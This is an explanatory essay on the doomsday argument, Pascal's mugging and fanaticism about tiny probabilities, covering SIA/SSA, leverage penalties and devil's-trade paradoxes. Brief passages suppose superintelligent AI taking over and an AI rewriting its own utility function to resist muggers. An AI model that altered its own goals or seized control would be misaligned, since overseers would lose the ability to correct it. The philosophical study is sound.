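Olum uses a thought experiment to explain why someone might accept this. A researcher has a huge pool of volunteers, each waiting alone. She tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she chooses ten volunteers at random and puts them in numbered rooms. If it lands tails, she does the same with 1,000. If she chooses you, you should be 99% confident that the coin landed tails, because you were 100 times more likely to be chosen on tails than on heads. If you then see that your room is one of the first ten, your confidence should return to 50%.

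Now suppose she had promised to include you however the coin landed. Being chosen would then be no evidence about the coin, so if you found yourself in one of the first ten rooms, you should be 99% confident of heads. The doomsday argument treats your existence as guaranteed in the same way. Olum objects that at most nine other people could have the same guarantee, since only ten people take part if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, most of the 1,000 participants can't reason as you do, whereas in real life everyone's existence seems equally accidental.

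Bostrom replies with the case of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the theories of the universe to two, which fit all the evidence equally well. One implies that there are a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. A cheap experiment will decide between them, but a philosopher tells the physicists not to bother, because the self-indication assumption already makes the second theory a trillion times more likely than the first. If they ran the experiment anyway and it favoured the first theory by a million to one, the philosopher would still favour the second by a million to one.

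Few people would listen to this philosopher. But someone who accepts only the self-sampling assumption is just as presumptuous in Schwarz's example, since they would tell physicists not to measure the digit. Brewer and colleagues' rule avoids the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion, because the random selection cancels the advantage of theories with more observers. But the rule still contains the 1/N factor, so it would make Adam just as confident about the deer.

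The doomsday argument can fail even without the self-indication assumption. Bostrom thinks it fails if there are many alien civilizations, because a random observer is more likely to be human if humans are numerous, and this makes up for the effect of being born early. Olum finds it very strange that our prospects would depend on aliens who are too far away ever to affect us.

Since each principle has absurd implications, a person can reasonably be unsure which is right. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that the doomsday argument is sound and a 90% chance that its effect cancels out. If they average the two results, weighted by those chances, their credence in an early end rises from 10% to about 19%. This is a substantial increase, but the result is still far below 99%. Averaging also treats a dispute about how to reason like ordinary uncertainty about the world, which some philosophers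 would reject.

### Being unusually influential

*Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen, 2019) bases the doomsday argument on influence instead of birth rank. Many people who worry about extinction believe we live at a uniquely dangerous time. Humanity has only recently become able to destroy itself, and if it survives the next few centuries, it may spread through space and be safe for a very long time. Anyone who can change the odds that humanity survives this period can affect everyone who comes later, which would make people alive now some of the most influential who will ever live.

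Suppose ten billion people live during the dangerous period. If humanity dies out soon, after a total of 100 billion people, those ten billion will make up 10% of everyone who ever lived. If humanity survives and the total reaches 100 trillion, they will make up only 0.01%. Being one of them is therefore 1,000 times more probable if extinction comes early. This raises a 5% credence in early extinction to 98%, because the odds go from 1:19 to 1,000:19. *Summary*, Harris's short guide to the argument, shows that the result isn't sensitive to the exact figures. If 200 billion people would live before an early extinction, the credence still rises to 96%.

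We could respond by accepting that humanity will probably die out soon, or by concluding that we have far less influence than we thought, perhaps because the problems are so complex that nothing we do makes a lasting difference. Mogensen compares people with so little influence to a herd of triceratops watching the asteroid approach. He leans towards the second response, though he isn't sure. That conclusion would leave p(doom) unchanged but greatly reduce the difference-making probability of anything we might do about it.

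He considers a third possibility, that the danger will never pass and so our period isn't special. But a constant 15% risk of extinction per century would give humanity less than a 50% chance of lasting 450 years.

How far we should move towards each reading depends on what we believed beforehand. Suppose we start with a 5% credence in early extinction and, independently, a 10% credence that our apparent influence is an illusion. Suppose also that, if it is an illusion, one person in ten would have it whether or not extinction comes early. Taking our apparent influence into account then raises our credence in early extinction to 34% and in the illusion to 69%. If we had started with only a 1% credence in the illusion, we would end up with 83% for early extinction and 17% for the illusion. The argument should therefore raise credence in early extinction most for people who start out very sure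 that they can change the long-term future.

Mogensen claims that his argument works even if you accept the self-indication assumption, which favours the longer future by 1,000 to 1. In his view, knowing "I am here now" cancels that advantage, because exactly one person occupies your place and time in either future. Learning your birth rank then adds nothing, since anyone who exists in both futures must have been born before the people who exist only in the longer one. But you can't infer from "I am here now" that you are unusually influential, so he treats this as new evidence, which nothing cancels.

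His own figures seem to count against this. In both futures, the ten billion influential people are among the first 100 billion to be born. Once you know that you are also among the first 100 billion, your chance of being influential is 10% in either future, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The argument assumes that influential people live in one early, dangerous period. Your influence would be new evidence if you had instead expected them to be scattered throughout history. People who reject the original argument because of the self-indication assumption therefore have good reason to reject this one too. Accepting both arguments does not justify counting the factor of 1,000 twice.

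### What it implies about AI

The doomsday argument doesn't identify a cause of extinction, so it gives you no reason to worry more about AI than about pandemics. If your 10% credence in early extinction consists of 4 percentage points for AI and 6 for everything else, the argument raises both in proportion, to about 40% and 59%.

The doomsday argument may not even predict that AI will replace us. If AI minds count as observers, a future in which they take over and multiply has as many observers as one in which humans flourish, so our early position is equally surprising in both. The table applies the argument to three possible futures. In the last two, only 200 billion humans ever live.

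| Future | Prior | After the argument, if AI minds count | After the argument, if only humans count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 trillion humans | 60% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| AI replaces humans, and 200 trillion AI minds follow | 30% | 0.3% | 75% |
| Extinction with no successors | 10% | 99.1% | 25% |

The probability of replacement by AI falls to 0.3% or rises to 75%, depending entirely on whether AI minds belong to the reference class.

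Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of reference class doesn't affect substantive conclusions, as long as the class is at least as broad as the question. Alice can use her evidence to estimate the total number of *Homo sapiens*, or of all members of the genus *Homo*, and the two estimates are compatible. By this rule, someone estimating how many humans and AI minds there will ever be should count both. But the rule doesn't settle whether AI systems have minds of the relevant kind, and the table shows that much can depend on this.

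*The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) suggests that if civilizations commonly build machine intelligences that outlast them, a randomly chosen observer might be more likely to be artificial than biological. By contrast, Pereira (2017) argues in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* that because we are not artificial, artificial minds probably won't become the majority of observers.

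Animals are a problem for Pereira's argument because they vastly outnumber humans, and if many of them are conscious, we are already very unusual observers. Pereira therefore weights each moment of experience by how much consciousness it involves, so that a human counts for far more than a mouse. By the same standard, a superintelligent AI would count for far more than a human. He argues that if anyone builds one such AI, many will probably follow, and they will account for most of the consciousness that ever exists. A random sample of consciousness would then almost certainly not be human. Since our own consciousness is human, he concludes that we will probably never build superintelligent AI.

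He can't say what would prevent superintelligence. It might be too difficult to build, or humanity might destroy itself first, so the argument is not necessarily good news. He also extends the argument to the whole universe, where superintelligence would have to be rare enough that minds like ours still make up a reasonable share of all consciousness.

Pereira considers the objection that there might be only a few superintelligent AIs, with most computing power going to other uses, such as simulations of people like us. He thinks these AIs would probably still account for most experience, because they could outlast humanity and because detailed simulations take a lot of computing power. This is plausible but far from certain. A large number of simulated humans would make our experience typical again.

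Superintelligent AI might also lack consciousness. The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer only manipulates symbols and so understands nothing. Pereira replies that individual neurons understand nothing either, and that people might build a conscious machine that works more like a brain. But even if AI can be conscious, the AI people actually build might not be. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that someone will build superintelligence, and a 50% chance that it would be conscious if they did. If conscious superintelligence would make experience like ours 1,000 times rarer, Pereira's argument lowers your credence in superintelligence only to 33%. Almost all of that 33% is for superintelligence without consciousness, which could still take over the world.

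The self-indication assumption also cancels this argument if we weight possible observers by consciousness in the same way. Someone who rejects that assumption should still take direct evidence into account. If progress in AI had made you 99.99% confident that conscious superintelligence was coming, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 against it would lower your confidence only to 91%.

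## Pascal's mugging

The doomsday argument reaches an extreme conclusion by turning a small probability into a large one. Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in which the probability stays tiny, but an absurd promise or threat dominates the expected-value calculation because its stakes grow faster than its probability shrinks.

The name comes from Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In it, a stranger demands five dollars and says he will otherwise use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill a number of people too large to write out. He is almost certainly lying, but if there is any chance he isn't, and every life counts equally, the expected number of lives saved by paying can be enormous.

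*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaced the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and offers to repay him many times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the man will keep his word at one in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal sensibly refuses, because such a large payment is much less likely than a small one.

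The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks how likely he is to deliver on any promise he might make, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. After hearing this, the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra days of happy life for the wallet. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and values every extra day equally. The offer is therefore worth 100 happy days in expectation, which is more than the wallet is worth, so he hands it over.

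### The difference from Pascal's wager

The real Pascal argued that it is rational to live as if God exists. A believer gains an infinite reward if God exists and loses only some time and effort otherwise. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinity, so it doesn't matter how unlikely God is. A standard reply is that other possible gods, including one who lets only atheists into heaven, would reward different behaviour. Every way of life then has the same infinite expected value, so the wager gives no reason to choose one over another.

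In the mugging, every promise is finite, so the exact probability matters. If Pascal had put the probability at 10⁻¹⁹, the expected value of the same offer would have been a tenth of a day, and he would have kept his wallet. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out that solving the known paradoxes of infinity would not resolve the mugging.

### How the stakes outrun the probability

Yudkowsky would give a random stranger less than a one in 10¹⁸ chance of having such powers, so he thinks Bostrom's numbers are too small to cause a problem. Much larger numbers do cause one, because a simplicity-based prior halves with each extra bit of description, and the stakes can grow faster than that.

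Suppose the stranger offers to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives. A full description of his powers, his motives and the world he comes from might well take more than 332 bits. That would put the prior below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the offer's expected value would be less than one life.

Now suppose he offers to save a googolplex lives, which is a 1 followed by a googol zeros. For the prior to fall as much as the stakes have risen, the description would need more than a googol bits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But a few words are enough to define a googolplex. If those words add 20 bits, the hypothesis becomes about a million times less probable, which is a tiny change compared with the increase in the stakes.

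Yudkowsky's original threat used a far larger number, 3↑↑↑↑3. One arrow means exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion 3s, and a fourth arrow repeats the three-arrow operation. A very short computer program could define this number.

The problem can arise without a mugger. Suppose an act has infinitely many possible consequences. The nth has a probability of 1/2ⁿ and stakes of 4ⁿ, which are gains when n is odd and losses when n is even. The sum 2 − 4 + 8 − 16 and so on does not converge, so the act has no defined expected value.

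de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that something similar happens to a very general kind of reasoner. This reasoner gives some probability to every computable hypothesis that fits the evidence, and those probabilities never fall below a positive limit that a program could calculate for each hypothesis. The proof constructs a series of hypotheses whose stakes repeatedly outgrow anything a program could calculate, so the probabilities can't shrink fast enough to keep up. If the reasoner's utility function is computable and has no upper or lower limit, no act has a defined expected utility, and that includes keeping the five dollars. A bounded utility function avoids the problem.

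### What makes someone exploitable

Pascal loses his wallet because he acts on expected value, sets no limit on how much happy days can be worth, and settles on a probability before he hears the offer. The mugger needs no evidence and can come back the next day. *Notes on Pascal’s mugging* (Branwen, 2009) compares such a person to a "money pump". If Pascal gave away a wallet every day for 50 years, each time with an independent 10⁻¹⁶ chance of a reward, his chance of ever receiving one would be about one in 550 billion.

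Pascal need not see this as a loss. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a friend warns Pascal that a whole gang is looking for people like him, and Pascal is delighted at the prospect of more good deals. By his own standards he is right, so anyone who thinks he is foolish has to reject one of his assumptions.

A policy of ignoring blackmail would deal with Yudkowsky's version, because nobody gains by threatening someone who never gives in. *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010) points out that the policy doesn't help with Bostrom's version, in which the mugger offers a trade.

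Yudkowsky was mainly worried about artificial intelligence. Most people would laugh at the mugger, but a program that maximized expected utility would act on the result of the calculation, however extreme. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) suggests that such a system might rewrite its utility function to protect itself from muggers.

### A penalty for controlling too many lives

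The economist Robin Hanson proposed an answer in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. If N people exist, only a few of them can have sole control over what happens to all N, so a randomly chosen person has at most roughly a 1/N chance of being one of them. The mugger's claim should therefore have a prior probability of about 1/N. The expected number of lives saved then stays at about one, however large a number he names.

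This "leverage penalty" contains the same 1/N as the doomsday argument, and the self-indication assumption would cancel it in the same way. The penalty needs adjusting for Bostrom's version, in which Pascal himself gets all the happy days. Counting moments of life instead of people would do this.

*Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013) explains the main objection. A mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and you refuse. He then opens a gap in the sky, and people in the next street scream. With a prior of one in a googolplex, you would still have to be certain that he won't save that many people, because overcoming the prior would take more than a googol bits of evidence, which your senses could never supply. It would always be more likely that your neurons had rearranged themselves by chance and produced a hallucination.

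The penalty could also force you to reject good science. Suppose a colleague finds simple equations that fit every observation of dark energy, but the equations imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. If the equations were right, people alive today could affect all those lives by preventing or causing human extinction. Under the penalty, you would therefore have to conclude that the equations were wrong, however well they fitted the data.

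Ordinary evidence can overcome the penalty when the stakes are smaller. Yudkowsky uses 10⁸⁰ centuries as a very rough figure for how much life the reachable universe might support. The prior probability of being one of the 100 billion or so humans on whom all those lives depend is then about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming this takes 226 bits of evidence, which you could get by looking around the room, as long as experiences like yours are rare elsewhere in the universe.

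You might also sensibly pay the mugger after seeing the gap in the sky, while remaining almost certain that he is lying. If such a sight is a billion times more probable when he is honest than when he is lying, it raises the probability that he is honest from 1/N to a billion divided by N. With N lives at stake, paying five dollars would then save an expected billion lives. Yudkowsky was uneasy about this. He said that if he saw the sky open, he would pay but also conclude that his prior had been a mistake, which an ideal Bayesian would never do.

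Even if the mugger offers no evidence, a 1/N chance of saving N lives means that five dollars saves one expected life, which is better than almost any charity. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complexity. Without the complexity penalty, the mugger could also list infinitely many values of N, each worth one expected life, for an infinite total.

We would also have to be extraordinarily confident that the leverage penalty is correct. If there is a one in a million chance that it isn't, expected value still favors paying the mugger, because a googolplex divided by a million is still enormous. Yudkowsky replies that being fallible doesn't justify giving every claim a one in a million chance, because there are far more than a million incompatible claims and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. This is a good reason to dismiss arbitrary claims,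 but it is less convincing against a rival theory of how to set priors, which may have serious arguments behind it.

### Shrinking unreliable estimates

Another answer is to treat the mugger's number as a very unreliable estimate. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. To account for this, a beer-rating site adds ten imaginary reviews to each beer at the site's average of 3.66. Under that rule, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

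Karnofsky applies the same idea to good deeds. Suppose experience tells you that the value of your possible actions follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates that a certain action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for the post. The adjusted value is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by one divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation):

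(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (X² + 1)

An estimate of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 shrinks to about 0.001, so the mugger deserves less attention as his promise grows. Someone who instead allowed a 99.99% chance that an estimate of X was worthless would still value the action at 0.0001X, which grows without limit as X grows.

The result depends on the error growing with the claim. If the error stayed at 10, an estimate of 1,000 would shrink only to 9.9. It also depends on the prior having thin tails, meaning that extreme values are extremely improbable. Under this bell curve, the chance that an action is worth 1,000 or more is less than 1 in 10^217,000, so the prior almost rules out the mugger's claim before he makes it.

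The table shows what happens if we add a one in a billion chance that the action really is worth what the mugger says.

| Claimed value, with an equally large error | Adjusted value, bell curve only | Adjusted value with the extra chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 trillion | 0.000000000001 | about 1,650 |

The extra chance makes no visible difference to the value of the smaller claims but determines the value of the largest. A bell curve is also a poor model of the mugger's offer, because he will almost certainly save nobody, and there is no particular reason to expect him to save half as many people as he promised.

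The philosopher Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, made a similar objection in a comment on the post. He agreed with adjusting estimates towards a prior but thought this kind of distribution was wrong for the mugger. Karnofsky replied that the distribution was more reasonable than Ord believed and that most of the post's arguments didn't depend on it. His advice to prefer charities with strong evidence may not depend on it, but his claim that larger threats deserve less weight does. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014) used medians because very fat-tailed distributions gave unrealistically high means. A median doesn't change with how good the best outcomes are, so it doesn't reflect the size of the mugger's offer.

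Russell examines a related adjustment, in which Pascal allows for his own mistakes about tiny probabilities. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, but Pascal can't tell them apart and guesses at random. The chance then averages about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ whatever he guesses. Each mugger promises enough that the offer seems to be worth 1.5 wallets by Pascal's guess. If he guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the offer is actually worth 0.75 wallets and he should refuse. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger has to promise far more, so the offer is actually worth about 7,500 wallets and he should accept. Pascal should therefore plan to pay only the muggers who seem less likely to be honest.

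In a more realistic version, Pascal's guesses are somewhat informative but can easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. He should then divide a probability estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225, which is enough to make him reject an apparent hundredfold expected return but not a thousandfold one. Allowing for error means the mugger has to offer more, but a large enough offer will still persuade Pascal.

### Choosing a prior in order to refuse

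Pascal could try to choose probabilities that fall fast enough to defeat every offer. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues the dialogue to show why this is difficult. Pascal says his chance of receiving x promised days is one in 10⁶ × (x + 1,000), so no promise can be worth a millionth of a day. The mugger then introduces his boss, who says that whenever he promises x days, 2ˣ other people silently promise the same. If he promises 100 days, and Pascal gives the boss's story only a one in 10¹⁸ chance, the offer is worth more than 100,000 days.

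Pascal can switch to probabilities that fall even faster, but the mugger can describe greater powers. If Pascal keeps changing his probabilities in response, he has to admit that he is doing it only to avoid paying. If he refuses to give any probabilities, he needs to explain why he gives them for other things.

*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* argues that the most promising justification for keeping the wallet is extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken. The problem is that we would be choosing a belief because we like the decision it leads to, when beliefs are supposed to guide decisions. Hanson avoids this by giving a separate reason for his penalty, and Karnofsky by basing his prior on experience. But experience of ordinary actions is very weak evidence about how quickly the probability of extraordinary ones should fall.

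### Opposite threats

Many people's first reaction is that the mugger might just as easily do the opposite of what he says and kill everyone *because* you paid. If the two possibilities are equally likely, they cancel, and you can keep your five dollars.

The chance that paying will save people and the chance that it will kill them would have to cancel almost perfectly to leave your decision unaffected. Suppose there is a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance that paying will save a googolplex people, and the chance that it will kill them is smaller by one part in a trillion. The difference is only 10⁻¹¹², but multiplying it by a googolplex still gives practically a googolplex. If the difference went the other way, you would have to do almost anything to avoid paying, so your decision would still depend on a tiny probability.

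The mugger's promise also makes an exact balance unlikely. In Ord and colleagues' example of the dropped pencil, nothing favoured either side. But people keep their promises more often than they do the exact opposite, so the mugger has given you a reason, however weak, to think that paying would help.

Hiller and Hasan reply that the mugger's words may be evidence against his claim, since someone with such powers would have little need for a wallet. If a real magician would be 1,000 times less likely than a fraud to ask for one, the request divides the odds that he is a magician by 1,000. This makes both his promise and its opposite less likely, but it doesn't make them equally likely.

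Their main defence is a version of the many-gods reply to Pascal's wager. For every reward Pascal might get by paying, there may be another he would get by refusing. For example, a second mugger might give him the same number of happy days because he refused the first. Pascal overlooks these possibilities because the mugger doesn't mention them. Once he takes them into account, he has no reason to think one set of rewards is worth more than the other.

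Pascal should still act on some small chances. He should step back from the mugger, for example, because this lowers the risk of being knocked out and no matching possibility offsets that benefit. Hiller and Hasan also accept that he should take the offer if the two sets of rewards don't balance. Their answer therefore depends on Pascal having no reason at all to favour one side, and a single promise may give him one.

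Matching possibilities in pairs is also unreliable when there are infinitely many of them. Suppose the possible rewards for paying and for refusing each contribute 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on to the expected value of that choice. If we match equal amounts, the difference is zero. If we match the 4 for paying with the 2 for refusing, the 8 with the 4, and so on, paying has the larger amount in every pair and still has a 2 left over. Neither series has a finite total to compare, so we need a reason to prefer matching equal amounts, even if it seems more natural.

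Looking for rival possibilities can still be useful when they don't cancel out, because money spent on one remote danger can't be spent on another. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) recommends three checks before acting on a tiny probability of a vast impact: a defensible lower limit on the probability, an upper limit on the impact, and a search for other hypotheses whose probability times impact is at least as large.

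## How much weight tiny probabilities can bear

Most people's first defence against Pascal's mugger is to dispute the probability that he will pay. A thought experiment can rule out that defence by fixing the probability. Humanity can either have hundreds of millions of years of peace and happiness for certain, or gamble on an even better future, with a one in a googol (10⁻¹⁰⁰) chance of winning and instant annihilation if it loses. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) expects most people to choose the certain future, however good the prize. Fanaticism is the thesis that some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better.

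### What fanaticism requires

The thesis has a form for gains and a form for losses, which Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, defines roughly as follows:

- Positive fanaticism: for any finite good x and any probability p above zero, there is a finite good y such that a chance p of y is better than x for certain.
- Negative fanaticism: for any finite loss x and any probability p above zero, there is a finite loss y such that x for certain is better than a chance p of y.

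Maximizing expected value leads to positive fanaticism only if value has no upper limit. If V(y) is the value of y, a chance p of y is worth p × V(y), so it is better than getting x for certain whenever V(y) is greater than V(x)/p. With no upper limit, some y always meets this condition, however small p is. An upper limit would restrict how much a tiny chance could be worth. Likewise, negative fanaticism follows only if there is no limit to how bad things can get.

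Someone can be a fanatic without maximizing expected value. A person who maximizes the expected square root of the number of lives saved would rather save 100 people for certain than take a one in a million chance of saving a trillion, but they would take the same chance of saving a quadrillion. Some theories shrink small probabilities instead, so that one in a million might count as one in a trillion, but a large enough prize makes up for that too.

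Tarsney defines anti-fanaticism as the opposite view, that reason requires us to have some limit. For some sure good and some small probability, we would always have to prefer the sure good to that chance of anything else, however good. People can reject fanaticism without accepting anti-fanaticism, because reason might require neither attitude.

### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

The main argument for fanaticism builds up to an extreme gamble in small steps. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 0.1% chance of failing. He then keeps making similar offers, each of which multiplies the years by 10 and the probability of getting them by 0.999.

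| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.7% |
| 693 | 1 followed by 693 zeros | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1 followed by 10,000 zeros | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | about 1 in 5 billion trillion |

Each trade looks worth making, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. If each ticket is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), the last ticket must be better than the first. The devil can start from any sure good and trade down to any probability above zero, so the argument leads to fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness.

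Refusing to trade for ten times as many years isn't enough to escape, because the devil can offer a googol times as many. Escaping requires holding that, at some point, no finite increase, however large, would make up for a tiny drop in probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity and find it about as hard to believe as recklessness.

The remaining option is to accept every trade but still prefer the first ticket to the last. Someone with those preferences would give the devil something to get the first ticket back, and the devil could then offer the same trades again. This is a money pump, a series of trades that each look good but together leave a person worse off than they could have been. Gustafsson (2022) uses money pumps to defend each of the axioms of expected utility theory.

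Perhaps we shouldn't trust our horror at the last ticket. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* cites evidence that people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. But this habit could also explain why the devil's trades look so good. Anyone who treats a 1% risk as zero will do the same with a 0.1% risk, and so will accept trade after trade without noticing that the risks add up.

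*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) suggests instead that when values are huge and formal decision theory gives bad results, we can do without it, as people did for most of history. People can turn down the last ticket without a theory, but they still have to decide which trade to refuse.

### Distant galaxies and ancient Egypt

People who reject fanaticism may have to base their choices on things they can't affect. Suppose a world that ever contains N billion good lives has a value of N/(N + 100), which can never exceed 1. You can either add a billion good lives for certain or take a 0.5% chance of adding 20 trillion.

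If people have lived 100 billion good lives so far, the certain option adds 0.00249 to the value of the world and the gamble adds 0.00248, so you should take the certain option. If they have lived 110 billion, the certain option adds 0.00226 and the gamble adds 0.00236, so you should gamble. You might need to know how well people lived in ancient Egypt, then, before you could decide. Beckstead and Thomas make a similar objection about lives in distant galaxies.

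Remote facts can sometimes be relevant, though. Suppose a black hole is about to destroy the Earth, and we have time to build only one of two escape ships. Each ship will work only if a different one of two equally likely theories is true. The first ship's theory implies that the universe is full of other civilizations, and the second's implies that we are alone. It seems reasonable to build the second ship, because if we are alone, our extinction would leave the universe with no civilizations.

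Wilkinson also argues against people who would never let a known fact about the past change their choice. The argument uses the widely accepted principle that we should prefer an option that stochastically dominates the alternative. One option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value and a better chance of reaching some.

Suppose you would rather save one life for certain than take a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving any number of people. You are also very unsure how much good and bad happened in the Indus Valley civilization, which flourished more than 3,000 years ago. Your uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but makes extreme values far more likely. You think there is a 50% chance that the true value is within 1,000 lives of your middle estimate.

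Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world's total value is above the middle of your range. Saving one life for certain raises that chance to 50.032%, while the gamble raises it to 50.05% if the prize is enormous. With a large enough prize, the gamble also gives you a better chance of reaching every other level, so it is the better choice. But you know in advance that if archaeologists discovered exactly how much value the Indus Valley contained, you would go back to preferring to save the one life, whatever the answer was.

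Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism. Whether it arises depends on how your uncertainty is distributed, and someone who knew enough about the past to rule out extreme values could avoid it.

Russell has a deeper objection to Beckstead and Thomas's argument, which relies on separability, the principle that adding the same distant prospect to two options never changes which is better. Russell uses a result by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane to show that separability conflicts with stochastic dominance.

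Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and lottery W creates 2ⁿ happy people if that happens on toss n. W then has a 1/2 chance of creating 2 people, a 1/4 chance of creating 4, and so on. Lotteries X and Y each have a 1/2 chance of creating 1 person, a 1/4 chance of creating 3, a 1/8 chance of creating 7, and so on. W is better than either, because at each probability it creates one more person. Separability then implies that running W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than running X here and Y there.

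Suppose an extra coin decides how X and Y work. If it lands heads, X creates 1 person and Y creates twice as many as W, minus 1. If it lands tails, they swap. This gives X and Y the chances described above. But X and Y together always create twice as many people as W, which is what two copies of W create. A result can't be better than an identical one, so either separability or stochastic dominance must be false.

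The argument for fanaticism would still work if we kept separability only for lotteries with a finite number of outcomes. But then we would need a reason to trust separability there after seeing it fail elsewhere. Russell doesn't find either argument for fanaticism persuasive and says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true.

### A game worth more than any of its prizes

W is a version of the St Petersburg game. In the original, which pays money, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, a 1/8 chance of $8, and so on. Each possible prize adds $1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite even though every prize is finite. Someone who maximized expected dollars would pay any finite price to play.

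Bernoulli's logarithm solves this problem for the original game, but not for games whose prizes grow fast enough. A player who started with nothing and whose utility was the logarithm of her money would value a ticket to the original game at only $4. But the logarithm has no upper limit, so a game that paid 2 to the power of 2ⁿ dollars would have infinite expected utility for her.

Beckstead and Thomas show that every fanatic, even one who rejects expected utility, must consider some game better than any prize it can give. For any prize, fanaticism implies that there is a second prize so good that a 1/2 chance of it is better than the first for certain, a third so good that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A game that offers a 1/2 chance of the second prize, a 1/4 chance of the third, and so on is therefore better than any of its prizes.

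This can make a fanatic choose something that is certain to turn out worse. Suppose she values every life saved equally and can choose between a ticket that saves four times as many people as the basic game and one that saves twice as many, both using the same coin. If she takes the fourfold ticket, she will see how many people it saves and can then swap that result for a basic ticket that uses a new coin.

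She knows she will want to swap for a basic ticket, because she prefers one to any finite number of lives. If she takes the fourfold ticket, she will therefore end up with a basic one. That is worse than a twofold ticket, so she takes the twofold one. If she had taken the fourfold ticket and kept it, she would have saved exactly twice as many people, however the coin landed.

She might avoid this by resolving never to swap, but keeping to that plan would mean acting against what she then thought best. Wilkinson objected that people who reject fanaticism can know that whatever they discovered would change their minds, but the fanatic is in the same position here.

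A fanatic could reply that no real game has unlimited prizes. If the game stopped after 100 tosses, its expected value would be only 100 lives, and she would keep a result of 128. This reply is reasonable for most people. But Beckstead and Thomas argue that, given a plausible further principle, a fanatic should prefer even the smallest chance of playing an unlimited game to any certain finite good, so she can't ignore the game just because it almost certainly doesn't exist.

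If a tiny chance of some finite prize is better than a sure good, the same chance of an infinite prize must also be better. This is the reasoning behind Pascal's wager. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilization that could build a lasting utopia but is not quite certain that infinite value is impossible. If its people reasoned this way, they would probably spend nearly everything they had on looking for infinite value and might never stop.

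### Putting a ceiling on value

Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism must accept at least one of two strange results. The ranking of two options may change when we multiply all the outcomes by the same amount, or a tiny difference in probability may matter more than any difference in the size of the prize. A ceiling on value or utility leads to the first result.

On the N/(N + 100) scale, where N is the number of good lives in billions, a 5% chance of 100 billion lives is worth 0.025 if nobody has lived yet. That is more than the 0.0099 from a certain billion. If we multiply both numbers of lives by 100, the ranking reverses, because the certain option is worth 0.5 and the gamble about 0.05. Wilkinson would accept this reversal for money but finds it absurd for moral value.

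People close to the ceiling become almost indifferent to further gains. Suppose 10 billion extra years of happy life would take someone nearly to the ceiling, and she can choose between two coin tosses. The first gives her those 10 billion years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives her 10⁸⁰ years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. She may choose the first to avoid the extra second of misery, because the additional years are worth so little to her.

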